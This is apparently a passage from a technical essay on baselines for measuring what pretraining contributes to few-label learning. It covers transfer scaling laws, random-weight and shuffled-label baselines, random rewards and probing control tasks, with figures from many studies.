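An older measure counts training data, which experimenters can observe, instead of ideal programs. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models started from random weights, and others had first trained on English text or on a mixture of text and non-Python code. The effective data transferred, *D*_T, is how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from random weights, to match the pretrained model's loss. For a model with 40 million weights that had trained on English and then on 300,000 characters of Python, *D*_T was about 1,000 times the amount of Python it had seen.

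When data was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

*D*_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and *N* the number of weights, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and word position. For transfer from English to Python, *k* was 19,000, *α* was 0.18 and *β* was 0.38. Adding other programming languages to the pretraining data raised *k* to 210,000, lowered *α* to 0.096 and left *β* unchanged. (For the 40-million-weight example, the formula gives a multiple of about 470, roughly half the measured one, so it is only a rough guide to single cases.)

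The label ratio applies the same idea to labels. In these terms it is (*D*_F + *D*_T)/*D*_F, which is close to *D*_T/*D*_F when data is scarce. In that case, the formula implies that ten times more fine-tuning data cuts the ratio by a factor of 6.6 and a model ten times larger raises it by a factor of 2.4. If labelled tasks behave similarly, one task could have a label ratio about 40 times higher at 30 labels than at 3,000. Hernandez and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to supervised tasks, since they only measured prediction of raw code.

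The formula also fails when data is plentiful. Small pretrained models never caught up with their from-scratch counterparts, even with 10 or 100 times the data a from-scratch model needs to get close to its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and suggest that pretraining left the weights hard to adapt. They didn't test whether better tuning would fix it.

Later measurements have not produced a general law. In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned T5, a language model from Google, to forecast time series. The from-scratch models stopped improving while the pretrained ones kept improving, so no amount of extra data would have closed the gap, which makes *D*_T in effect infinite. That conclusion holds only if the from-scratch models trained as well as they could, which is doubtful because the larger ones ended up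 with higher loss than the smaller ones. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly heart-signal models' loss on unfamiliar datasets fell as the models or their pretraining data grew. The rates differed with the architecture and with whether pretraining used labels, so a formula fitted to one kind of model may not hold for another.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) estimates the most that unlimited pretraining could contribute to a task. The estimate helps in deciding whether to collect more labels or more pretraining data, but it doesn't show what a particular model had already learned.

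### When the baseline is still at chance

With a few dozen labels, a from-scratch network usually scores at or near chance, so the vertical gap is roughly the pretrained model's score minus a constant. On a balanced yes/no task, chance is 50%, so a pretrained model that reaches 90% has a gap of about 40 points whether the task is easy or hard. In the earlier two-task example, both from-scratch networks would probably be near chance at 32 labels, although one learns its task with 200 labels and the other needs 8,000.

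The GSM8K comparison has this problem, since subtracting 1.1 from 67.6 hardly changes it. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (Zolkepli, 2026) has it too. The study fine-tuned multilingual speech recognition models on at most 1,000 recordings in each of 50 languages, 82 hours in all. The best model got 9.5% of characters wrong. The same architectures trained from random weights did at least 60 percentage points worse, getting roughly 70% or more of characters wrong. Zolkepli concludes that the gain is transfer from pretraining, which is surely right. But models that have learned so little would do badly on easy and hard languages alike, so the size of the gap doesn't indicate how hard these languages are.

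An experiment with frozen random features shows how the gap depends on the number of labels. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained small classifiers on the internal activity of LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word. One task was to label each word's part of speech. The other was supertagging, which uses 1,327 tags to describe how a word combines with those around it. They also compared the classifiers with a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data.

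| Accuracy (%) by share of training sentences used | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, pretrained network | 94.8 | 96.1 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech, random network | 79.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Part of speech, lookup table | 81.8 | 88.6 | 89.9 |
| Supertags, pretrained network | 83.9 | 90.1 | 93.1 |
| Supertags, random network | 62.0 | 77.0 | 85.4 |
| Supertags, lookup table | 62.3 | 68.3 | 71.6 |

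The network scores are for the best layer. With all the labels, pretraining appears to add 3 points on part-of-speech tagging and 8 on supertagging. With 1% of the sentences, it appears to add 15 and 22 points, respectively. That 1% is still several hundred sentences with every word tagged, more labels than most few-label experiments use.

The best remedy is to train the baseline on more labels until it matches the pretrained model's score, and to report how many times more labels it needed. This requires a large labelled dataset even if the claim is about learning from 32 examples.

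Experimenters can also add a reference learner that does learn from few labels. With 1% of the sentences, the lookup table beat the random network on both tasks, so it was the stricter baseline for measuring what pretraining had added. If a table or a word-counting classifier matches the pretrained model at 32 labels, the task is easy, and that is enough to explain the model's steep curve. If the simple learner fails, the task may still be easy for other learners.

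### What else the gap includes

If the randomly initialized baseline performs above chance but still trails the pretrained model, the gap includes the effects of everything that pretraining changed in the network, such as knowledge of grammar and word meaning that would help on almost any language task.

Pretraining can help even when it had no apparent connection with the task. *Tab2Visual* (2025) describes a method that turns rows of a data table into images and classifies them with a network pretrained on photographs. Compared with training the same network from scratch under otherwise identical settings, pretraining raised the average AUC by 7.5 points on smaller datasets and by about 1 point on larger ones. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so chance is 50%.) Photographs contain no information about what a table's columns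 mean, so the benefit must have been general. Zolkepli's speech models may have benefited in a similar way. On the 12 languages that no model lists as supported, every model got at least 46% of characters wrong before fine-tuning, and the best got 11.7% wrong afterwards. Most of that gain probably came from a general ability to process speech, though some models may have been pretrained on related languages.

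Part of the benefit may not involve learned features at all. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Besides random and pretrained weights, they tried a third starting point, which they called Mean Var. For each layer, they computed the mean and variance of the pretrained weights and drew new random weights from a bell curve with the same mean and variance. This preserves the typical size of the weights and destroys everything the network had learned to recognize. These are the results for ResNet-50, a standard image network:

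| AUC (%) by number of training images | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 93.3 | 95.3 | 95.9 |
| Random weights at pretrained scale (Mean Var) | 94.4 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| Pretrained weights | 94.8 | 95.7 | 96.0 |

At 10,000 images, weight scale alone accounts for 1.1 of the 1.5 points that we would attribute to pretraining if we compared it only with an ordinary random start. The differences are small, and Raghu and colleagues give no spread for these runs. They also used fixed training settings throughout, so the better scale may partly have made up for settings that didn't suit the ordinary random start. Still, Mean Var takes only one extra run and controls for weight scale, which has nothing to do with knowledge. Whether scale matters as much for a large language model with a few dozen labels is an open question.

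The gap between pretrained and from-scratch networks also depends on their size. With 5,000 retinal images, pretraining raised ResNet-50 from 92.2% to 94.6%, a gain of 2.4 points. On the same images and labels, a simpler network about a third as large gained 0.3 points, from 93.6% to 93.9%. Without pretraining, the smaller network scored 1.4 points higher than ResNet-50, so more than half of the ResNet's deficit came from using a network too large for the data. Modern language models are hundreds of times larger, so a from-scratch copy of one may learn very poorly from a small dataset. Experimenters should also train smaller networks from scratch and compare the pretrained model with the best of them, because an oversized baseline can overstate how many labels the task requires.

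### Random networks can be strong

Even before training, a network's architecture makes some patterns easy to learn and others hard, and sometimes its random weights already compute much of what the task requires.

Zhang and Bowman's random LSTMs came within 3 points of the pretrained network on part-of-speech tagging when the classifier had all the labels. They propose that a random network gives each word a distinctive pattern of activity that also carries traces of nearby words, so a classifier with enough labels can memorize which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify neighbouring words from the network's activity. The classifiers did better with the untrained networks than with any of the trained ones, which supports the explanation. The result also suggests that pretrained networks score well on tagging for a different reason, because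 they keep less of the information that memorization would need.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) reports even stronger results with transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Zhong and Andreas froze the internal layers at random values and trained only the input and output layers, which translate symbols into the network's internal code and back. These networks reached 100% accuracy on four tasks: adding numbers modulo 199, adding ten-digit numbers, retrieving an item from a list, and checking whether parentheses balance. A fully trained LSTM reached only 53% on the ten-digit sums. Training the output layer alone was not enough. On new modular addition problems, for example, accuracy was 0.4%.

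The random transformer did poorly, however, on tasks that require storing many facts. It memorized under 5% of the entries in a table of arbitrary associations, compared with 81% for a fully trained transformer. It was also much worse than the trained one at predicting the text of children's stories.

These results weaken one argument for latent competence, which is that if fine-tuning a small part of a pretrained model produces an ability, the frozen part must have learned it in pretraining. A frozen network with random weights can also supply what is needed for some algorithmic tasks. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a fully random transformer reproduce a kernel estimator, a standard method that predicts a value by averaging known examples and giving more weight to those nearby. So a response to prompting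 alone does not in principle require pretraining either.

Neither result shows that random networks learn from few labels. Zhong and Andreas generated new examples for every training step on three of their four tasks, so labels were unlimited there. The theorem concerns what prompts can achieve in principle. The frozen random version is worth running whenever the evidence for elicitation is that only a few weights had to change.

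A strong random baseline can also hide an ability that a pretrained model already had, so a gap near zero or below it is weak evidence about what the model could do before it was trained on the labels. If both networks reach 95% at 1,000 labels, the pretrained one may have had the ability from the start, and the small gap shows only that the labels were enough for the other to learn it. Pretrained weights can even be a worse starting point than random ones. In the forecasting experiments, Riachi and colleagues also tried a version of T5 that had received further training to follow instructions. It did worse than random weights over the first 6 million units of data, although it was the better model on language tasks.

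### Settings chosen for the pretrained model

Many studies choose their training settings for the pretrained model and then reuse them for the baseline. This isn't a fair comparison, even though everything except the weights is the same. The from-scratch runs in *Tab2Visual*, for example, used the same settings as the pretrained ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.000001 when training all the weights, and describe no separate search for the random networks. Rates that low suit small adjustments to a good set of weights, but may leave random weights close to their initial values. The baseline of 1.1% on GSM8K could therefore be too low, although tuning alone is very unlikely to bring it near 67.6%.

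The bias can also favor training from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues took their settings from earlier work on training language models from scratch, which may have disadvantaged the pretrained models. On their smallest datasets, training also ended before the warm-up period, in which the learning rate gradually rises, was complete. The schedule may therefore have affected the results where pretraining mattered most.

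On the smallest dataset in the Python experiments, models trained from scratch needed two to five times as many passes through the data as pretrained models. Stopping both after the same number of passes would end the baseline's training too early.

The baseline's score on its own training examples helps to identify why it failed. If the network can't reproduce the labels it trained on, the learning rate or training time is probably at fault, and the run provides little evidence about the task. If it reproduces them perfectly but scores at chance on new examples, it has memorized the labels without finding the rule, and the obvious next step is to add more labels. Experimenters should also check whether the baseline's best learning rate was the highest or lowest they tried. If so, they need to widen the range before they attribute the gap to pretraining.

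## What do shuffled labels rule out?

Unlike training from random weights, the shuffled-label baseline keeps the pretrained model. It also keeps the inputs but shuffles their labels, which breaks the link between each input and its label. For example, if eight of sixteen film reviews are labeled "positive" and eight "negative", the experimenter randomly reassigns those sixteen labels among the reviews and trains the model as before. The test set usually keeps its true labels.

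If a model does as well with shuffled labels as with real ones, its accuracy didn't depend on the correct pairing of inputs and labels. Fine-tuned models usually fall to chance instead, which shows that the pairing mattered. That result rules out several faults in the experiment, but we can learn little about pretraining from it, because accuracy falls to chance on easy and hard tasks alike.

### The permutation test behind it

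The procedure comes from the permutation test, which statisticians have used since the 1930s. Suppose a model fine-tuned on real labels scores 90% on held-out reviews. To find out whether luck could explain this, the experimenter repeats the training on *m* shuffled versions of the labels and counts the number *b* that score 90% or more. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{m + 1}$$

The added ones count the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. If none of 99 shuffled runs reaches 90%, *p* is 0.01.

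A small p-value rejects the hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the inputs. That hypothesis was already implausible for film reviews and their sentiment. The test is also weak when labels are very scarce. Four labels, two per class, have only six arrangements, so even a perfect score can't bring *p* below 1/6.

### Faults that it catches

If accuracy on shuffled labels stays above chance over many shuffles, something other than the pairing of texts with their true labels is producing it. One possibility is leakage, where information about the test answers reaches the model, or the person tuning it, before the test. Suppose an experimenter cuts each review into sentences, gives every sentence its review's label, and splits the sentences at random into training and test sets. Sentences from the same review end up in both sets, so a model can score well by recognizing the film's title.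 To expose this leak, the experimenter has to shuffle the labels among whole reviews before cutting them up, then check whether accuracy against the shuffled labels stays above chance. Shuffling only the training sentences' labels after the split would hide the leak, because the title would no longer indicate the right label.

Tuning on the test set is another form of leakage. With 100 test reviews, the accuracy of a model that guesses has a standard deviation of 5 points around 50%. If the experimenter tries 16 such settings and keeps the best, and the settings' errors are independent, the best accuracy will average about 59%. Repeating the whole search on shuffled labels reveals this nine-point inflation.

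Shuffled labels don't rule out every leak. If reviews end with a rating such as "8/10", the rating reveals the real label but not the shuffled one. Accuracy on shuffled labels then falls to chance, and the experiment looks sound despite the leak.

Shuffled labels reveal scoring errors more reliably. A scorer may accept blank answers as correct, or the experimenter may take chance to be 50% when 90% of the reviews are positive. Either mistake makes the shuffled score look too good, as well as the real one.

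Shuffled labels also help separate learning the answer format from learning the task, because they still contain the permitted answer words. Je and Raffel's model, for example, rose from 26% to 88% on RTE. If shuffled labels had raised its accuracy to 50%, only the other 38 points would have depended on how inputs were paired with labels.

### Random labels and excess description length

Donoway and colleagues use random labels as a check on EDL, which is the prequential codelength minus the number of training examples times the final test loss. Suppose there are *k* possible labels, all equally likely and independent of the input. Whatever probabilities *q* the model gives them, its expected loss on a label it hasn't seen is

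$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{y} -\log_2 q(y) \;\geq\; \log_2 k$$

The two sides are equal only if the model gives every label the same probability. A model that does so throughout pays log₂ *k* bits for each of the *n* training labels, and its final test loss is also log₂ *k*. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{EDL}] = n\log_2 k - n\log_2 k = 0$$

For 100 shuffled yes/no labels, EDL is 100 bits minus 100 bits, or zero. Memorizing the training labels doesn't lower either number. Donoway and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that EDL fell to near zero when they shuffled the labels in their language-model experiments.

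The result holds only for a model whose predictions start and stay close to even odds. After many passes through 100 shuffled yes/no labels, a network may be 95% confident about every new review but right only half the time, which gives a test loss of 2.2 bits per label. If its loss on the first pass was about 1 bit per label, its EDL is 100 − 220 = −120 bits. Donoway and colleagues allow for such cases and interpret a negative expected EDL as a sign that training made the model's predictions worse.

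A pretrained model can also err in the other direction. Suppose it initially assigns 95% probability to "positive" for a glowing review. Its loss on shuffled labels then averages 2.2 bits per label until it learns to give both labels equal probability. If that takes ten labels, EDL is about 12 bits, even though the model has learned only that the labels follow no rule. A small positive EDL on shuffled labels can therefore simply mean that the model's initial predictions were confident.

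### Why difficulty drops out

For any balanced yes/no task, the expected accuracy after shuffling the training labels is exactly 50% if the learner has no initial preference about which label goes with which kind of input. Reversing all of such a learner's training labels reverses all its predictions. Every shuffled labelling is as likely as the one with all its labels reversed, and if the learner scores 70% after training on one, it scores 30% after training on the other. Each such pair therefore averages 50%.

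This argument does not depend on the rule behind the real labels. In the earlier example of exclamation marks and sentiment, subtracting a shuffled score of 50% from the pretrained model's 90% leaves 40 points on each task, even though the network trained from random weights needed 40 times as many labels for sentiment as for exclamation marks.

Other measurements on the shuffled run have the same limitation. Suppose both tasks use the same 32 reviews, the same two label words and sixteen labels of each kind. After shuffling, the two training sets come from the same random process. The two baselines' training losses, codelengths and training times can therefore differ only by chance, so none of them can measure how hard either task is.

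### How fast a network memorizes shuffled labels

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that modern networks can perfectly fit training data with random labels. An experimenter might therefore compare how quickly a network fits real and shuffled labels. If it fits the real ones much faster, it has found a pattern in them. But both speeds also depend on what the network learned earlier, even if it was unrelated to the task.

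Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, show how strong this dependence can be. They trained an image network on the real classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and attached an extra layer to predict a fixed random label for each training photograph. Only that layer trained on the random labels, and by the end it got about 70% of them right. When they froze the network at its random starting weights and trained the same layer on top, the layer failed to fit the random labels.

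The trained network's features evidently differed enough between individual photographs for a single layer to memorize their labels. A pretrained language model may likewise memorize shuffled labels faster than the same network trained from scratch, even if it learned nothing about the task in pretraining. The effect could be smaller in few-label experiments, because they normally use new examples, whereas Becker and colleagues used photographs that the network had already trained on. Maennel and colleagues even found in 2020 that networks trained on random labels often learned real ones faster afterwards.

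### Sixteen labels are too few to scramble reliably

With few labels, a shuffle often leaves much of the original labelling in place. Sixteen labels, eight per class, can be arranged in 12,870 ways. A shuffle leaves exactly 12 labels correct when six of the eight "positive" labels stay on positive reviews, because six of the eight "negative" labels then stay correct too. There are 28 ways to choose the six on each side, so 28² = 784 arrangements do this. Another 64 leave 14 correct, and one leaves all 16.

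| Labels still correct, out of 16 | Arrangements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 849 | 6.6% |
| 10 | 3,136 | 24.4% |
| 8 | 4,900 | 38.1% |
| 6 | 3,136 | 24.4% |
| 4 or fewer | 849 | 6.6% |

A model that can already classify sentiment may be able to identify the task from twelve correct labels and four wrong ones. It could disregard the four wrong labels and score 95% on held-out reviews after training on "random" labels. An experimenter who ran only this shuffle might wrongly conclude that the test set had leaked.

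Networks do learn from labels much noisier than these. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained image networks after replacing between 20% and 100% of the labels with random ones. With ten classes and 80% of the labels replaced, about 28% are still correct, because some random labels happen to be right, while each wrong class gets only about 8%. At every noise level below 100%, accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose early in training, then fell as the networks memorized the wrong labels. Simple classifiers applied to the networks' internal activity usually kept more of that early accuracy than the networks' own outputs did. A shuffled baseline can therefore also depend on when training stops.

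The number of shuffles to average depends on how much scores vary between them. In an extreme case, a model follows whichever direction the majority of its labels supports. It scores 95% when ten or more of the sixteen labels are correct, 5% when six or fewer are, and 50% when there is a tie. Its mean is 50%, but the standard deviation between shuffles is about 35 points, so averaging five shuffles leaves a standard error of 16 points and averaging 50 leaves one of 5. At 16 labels, 50 to 100 shuffles is therefore sensible, and 99 also allows a p-value as low as 0.01. If the first few shuffled runs differ by only a few points, five or ten are enough to estimate the mean.

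With 32 labels, only 0.6% of balanced shuffles leave at least three quarters of the labels correct, so a strong accidental signal is rare. However, the results of a model that follows very slight majorities would still vary widely from one shuffle to another.

To remove any overall lean toward the true labelling, the experimenter can use only arrangements with exactly eight correct labels. These runs make a cleaner baseline but can't supply a p-value, because the permutation test needs shuffles drawn from all arrangements. Alternatively, the experimenter can run each shuffle together with its mirror image, which cancels the lean within each pair.

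The individual shuffled runs are also worth plotting. A network trained from random weights on a hard task will stay near 50% on every shuffle, while a model with prior knowledge may score very high on some shuffles and very low on others. But wide scatter doesn't establish prior knowledge, because an untrained network's shuffled runs may also scatter if the rule is simple enough for it to find with 16 labels.

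### When random labels still help

The mirror-image argument assumes that the learner has no preference between the labels. A pretrained model usually has one, because it has seen the words "positive" and "negative" many times. If its accuracy after shuffling stays well above 50% on average, and the experimenter has ruled out leaks and scoring errors, the model must already have connected inputs to labels before it saw the shuffled labels. This is the one case where shuffled labels rule out task difficulty as the explanation, since a learner without that preference averages 50% on easy tasks too.

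Fine-tuning rarely produces this evidence, because repeated training on wrong labels can overwrite what the model had already learned. A few-shot prompt puts a handful of labelled examples in the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested such prompts on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with six language models ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. Replacing the correct labels of the 16 examples with random ones usually lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. Other changes often lowered them more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the input.

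Min and colleagues conclude that the models recover the link between inputs and labels from somewhere other than the pairings in the prompt. The examples mainly convey what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to lay them out. One exception in their results is GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, which lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label in the prompt was wrong.

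Later work found more exceptions. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), Yoo and colleagues reported that the value of correct labels varies greatly with the task and the setup. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that large models follow deliberately reversed labels in a prompt, while small ones tend to ignore them. So if random labels barely change a model's performance, the model may already be able to do the task, or it may learn poorly from prompts.

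In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested how well simpler methods, such as prompts with random labels, could reproduce the success reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They had Llama 3.1 base models judge whether solutions to GSM8K problems were correct, which of two chatbot replies was better, and whether answers to questions about common misconceptions were true. On these tasks, prompts with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correctly labelled examples.

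The effect of random labels varies by task. For chatbot replies, a prompt with a single randomly labelled example scored within a point of prompts with correct labels. On GSM8K, random labels levelled off at about 61% and correct ones at about 68%, so the correct pairings did help there. On a fourth task, guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, random labels lowered the model's score clearly below its zero-shot level of about 75%.

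These gains are good evidence of latent competence, though some of the improvement probably came from learning the format. Shrivastava and colleagues also found a limit to what a model can do without correct labels. When they enlarged the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly 10 points, while the label-free methods they tested gained less, usually nothing. They suggest that the models learned something new in the larger runs.

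A failure with random labels is much harder to interpret. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces harder datasets and includes random-label prompts among its baselines. One dataset consists of political statements that a model can sort by either factual accuracy or political leaning. Most methods sorted them by leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Without informative labels, a model may use whichever distinction is most salient, so a low score doesn't show that it can't make the other one.

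### Random rewards

In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of random labels is random rewards. Normally, a model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, assigned the rewards at random instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized in mathematics, still gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 test, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, replied that Qwen had probably seen the test during pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, but it reproduced none of the problems from a test published later. Wu and Zhang's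 team then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady gains on these, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement.

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so a reliable gain must come from something already in the model or in the training problems. That could be a skill, a memorized answer or better handling of the format. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen's apparent gain only brought it up to the score it already had without its official chat template.

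Contamination does not explain every case. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, using snapshots of OLMo 2. In a snapshot taken soon after the model moved from general web text to a more selective mix of training data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, ending between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve snapshots from this later stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the 26.8-point gain, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. The average is the right figure to use because picking the best run requires the correct answers, which the experiment was meant to withhold. *Checking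 the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, treats the cause of the gains as an open question because the studies differ in prompts, models and training settings.

Mao and colleagues also illustrate why a failed random-reward run is not evidence of a missing ability. At the end of the general web-text stage, OLMo 2 solved 2.5% of the problems. Random rewards added 4.3 points on average, and correct rewards added 79.5. The correct rewards may have taught the model arithmetic, or they may have brought out an existing skill that random rewards could not. We can't tell which from this comparison.

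## What do control tasks add?

A model trained on shuffled labels can't learn anything that carries over to new examples. A control task also uses random labels, but it gives every occurrence of a word the same label, so a model that memorizes each word's label can do well on held-out text. Comparing accuracy on the control task and the real task shows whether memorizing words could account for the real score. It doesn't show how hard the real task is, because the control labels don't depend on the real task's rule.

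### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the method for probes, the simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, such as noun, verb and adjective. They build the control task as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the text.
2. For each word, draw one of the 45 tags at random, using the tags' frequencies in the real data.
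3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.

If a control task randomly assigns the adjective tag to "run", the word counts as an adjective in both "a morning run" and "they run". The task assigns a tag to "runs" separately, so no rule about spelling, meaning or grammar helps. The classifier has to recognize each word and remember its tag, and it can only guess on words absent from training.

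The recipe needs a small change when the possible answers vary from sentence to sentence. In dependency edge prediction, for example, the classifier finds the word that a given word attaches to grammatically, as an adjective attaches to its noun. The control task randomly assigns each word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

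$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

### Similar accuracy, different selectivity

Hewitt and Liang applied the method to ELMo, a pretrained language model with two LSTM layers. A linear classifier on the first layer got 97.2% of part-of-speech tags and 71.2% of control tags right, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A classifier with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger classifier could learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy of 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points.

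The most useful comparison is between a trained network and a random one:

| Linear classifier, % correct | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with random weights | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Training the LSTM raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. But the classifier was worse at memorizing words from ELMo's second layer than from the random LSTM, so Hewitt and Liang conclude that the classifier must have relied on something else that ELMo had learned. This fits Zhang and Bowman's finding that a trained network does much better than a random one when the classifier has few labelled sentences. However, the random LSTM received ELMo's pretrained word vectors as input, so the comparison covers only what ELMo learned about words in context, not what it learned about words in isolation.

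Selectivity doesn't measure how much of the real-task score is beyond what memorizing can explain, because a classifier might be able to memorize 75.7% of arbitrary tags without using that ability on the real task. To find out how well memorizing works on the real task, we need to test it there. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar et al., 2026) does this for subject–verb agreement, where a classifier predicts from the preceding words whether a verb will be singular or plural. A lookup table that used only the last word before the verb scored 84.7%, compared with 66.9% for always giving the more common answer. No control task would reveal this, because random labels remove any connection between the words and the real answers.

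Selectivity can be negative. In two Pythia language models, Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity at every stage of pretraining for two properties: a word's distance from the word it attaches to and its depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. Both depend on the rest of the sentence, so they were harder for a linear classifier to learn than a memorized label for each word. Selectivity on both tasks rose steadily during pretraining, and the negative scores don't mean that the models lacked the information.

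### Should memorizing count against a classifier?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the best possible model for a control task is a pure memorizer. It stores the tag of each training word and gives the most common tag to every other word. If *u* is the share of test words that are absent from training, and *g* is the accuracy of that guess on them, its accuracy is

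$$1 - u\,(1 - g)$$

Choosing classifiers for high selectivity therefore favours those that memorize badly. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to favour them, because knowing a language includes having memorized a lot about its words. They add that control tasks differ from language in a basic way, because they give a word the same tag everywhere, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

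They also reject the distinction between a representation that encodes the task and a classifier that learns it. In their view, a probe estimates how much information a representation contains about the labels, so the most accurate classifier is always the best one to use. They prove that BERT, a pretrained language model, keeps all the information a sentence contains about its grammar if it never gives two words in context the same representation. By the same reasoning, a random network that meets this condition does too.

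This argument is correct, but it means total information is the wrong measure of what pretraining contributes. Pretraining can make information easier to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't define ease of extraction. The number of labels a classifier needs is one workable definition. Hewitt and Liang's preference for simple classifiers makes sense on this view, since a simple classifier can use only information that is easy to extract. But a learning curve measures ease of extraction more directly than a limit on the classifier's size does.

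In place of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions, which keep the real labels and simplify the representation. They replace each word's representation in context with one that depends only on the word. The gain is the information that this step loses:

$$\text{gain} = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

*T* is the tag, *R* the full representation and *c*(*R*) the simplified one. *H* is the uncertainty that remains about the tag, in bits. In practice, Pimentel and colleagues estimate it with the test loss of the best of 50 classifiers. These are some of their results for part-of-speech tags:

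| Bits of uncertainty left per tag | BERT, word in context | Pretrained vector for the word | Word identity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 |

BERT did better than the pretrained word vectors in only five of eleven languages. In theory it can't do worse, because removing context can't add information. It did worse in Turkish and Tamil because the classifiers had limited training data and didn't extract all the information in BERT's representations. So the method, though meant to measure how much information is present, partly measures how easy it is to extract.

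The choice of control function determines which part of pretraining the gain reflects. The pretrained word vectors also came from a large body of text, so the gain over them is the benefit of context. The control in the last column is more relevant to label counts and can serve as a reference learner, because its word vectors start out random and are trained only on the labels. In Tamil, with only 6,329 labelled training words, BERT's gain over this control was 0.99 bits per tag, compared with 0.41 in English, which had 203,762. A control function therefore gives some indication of how hard the real task is for a learner given only the word's identity.

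### Control accuracy depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang say that only the classifier can learn a control task, since no network could have learned the random tags in pretraining. If the score depended only on the classifier, it would be the same whichever network the classifier read from. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by comparing the smallest GPT-2 with a copy whose weights were reset to random values. They used two classifiers and a trained prompt, a sequence of 200 adjustable vectors placed before the input while the network stays frozen.

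| % correct | Control tags, pretrained | Control tags, random | Selectivity, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt | 74.5 | 7.7 | 19.8 |
| Classifier with a hidden layer | 69.6 | 45.7 | 24.4 |
| Linear classifier | 48.8 | 35.8 | 40.8 |

Control accuracy fell with all three methods. A likely reason is that pretraining makes words easier to tell apart, so a classifier can more easily assign an arbitrary tag to each. Becker and colleagues' results with random labels on image networks are consistent with this explanation.

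The two baselines also disagree about which method is most trustworthy. By selectivity, the trained prompt is the worst of the three. But on the random network it got only 13.1% of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.6% from always giving the most common tag, so it seems to learn very little on its own. (Li and colleagues trained every method for a single pass through the data, which may have been too short for the random network.)

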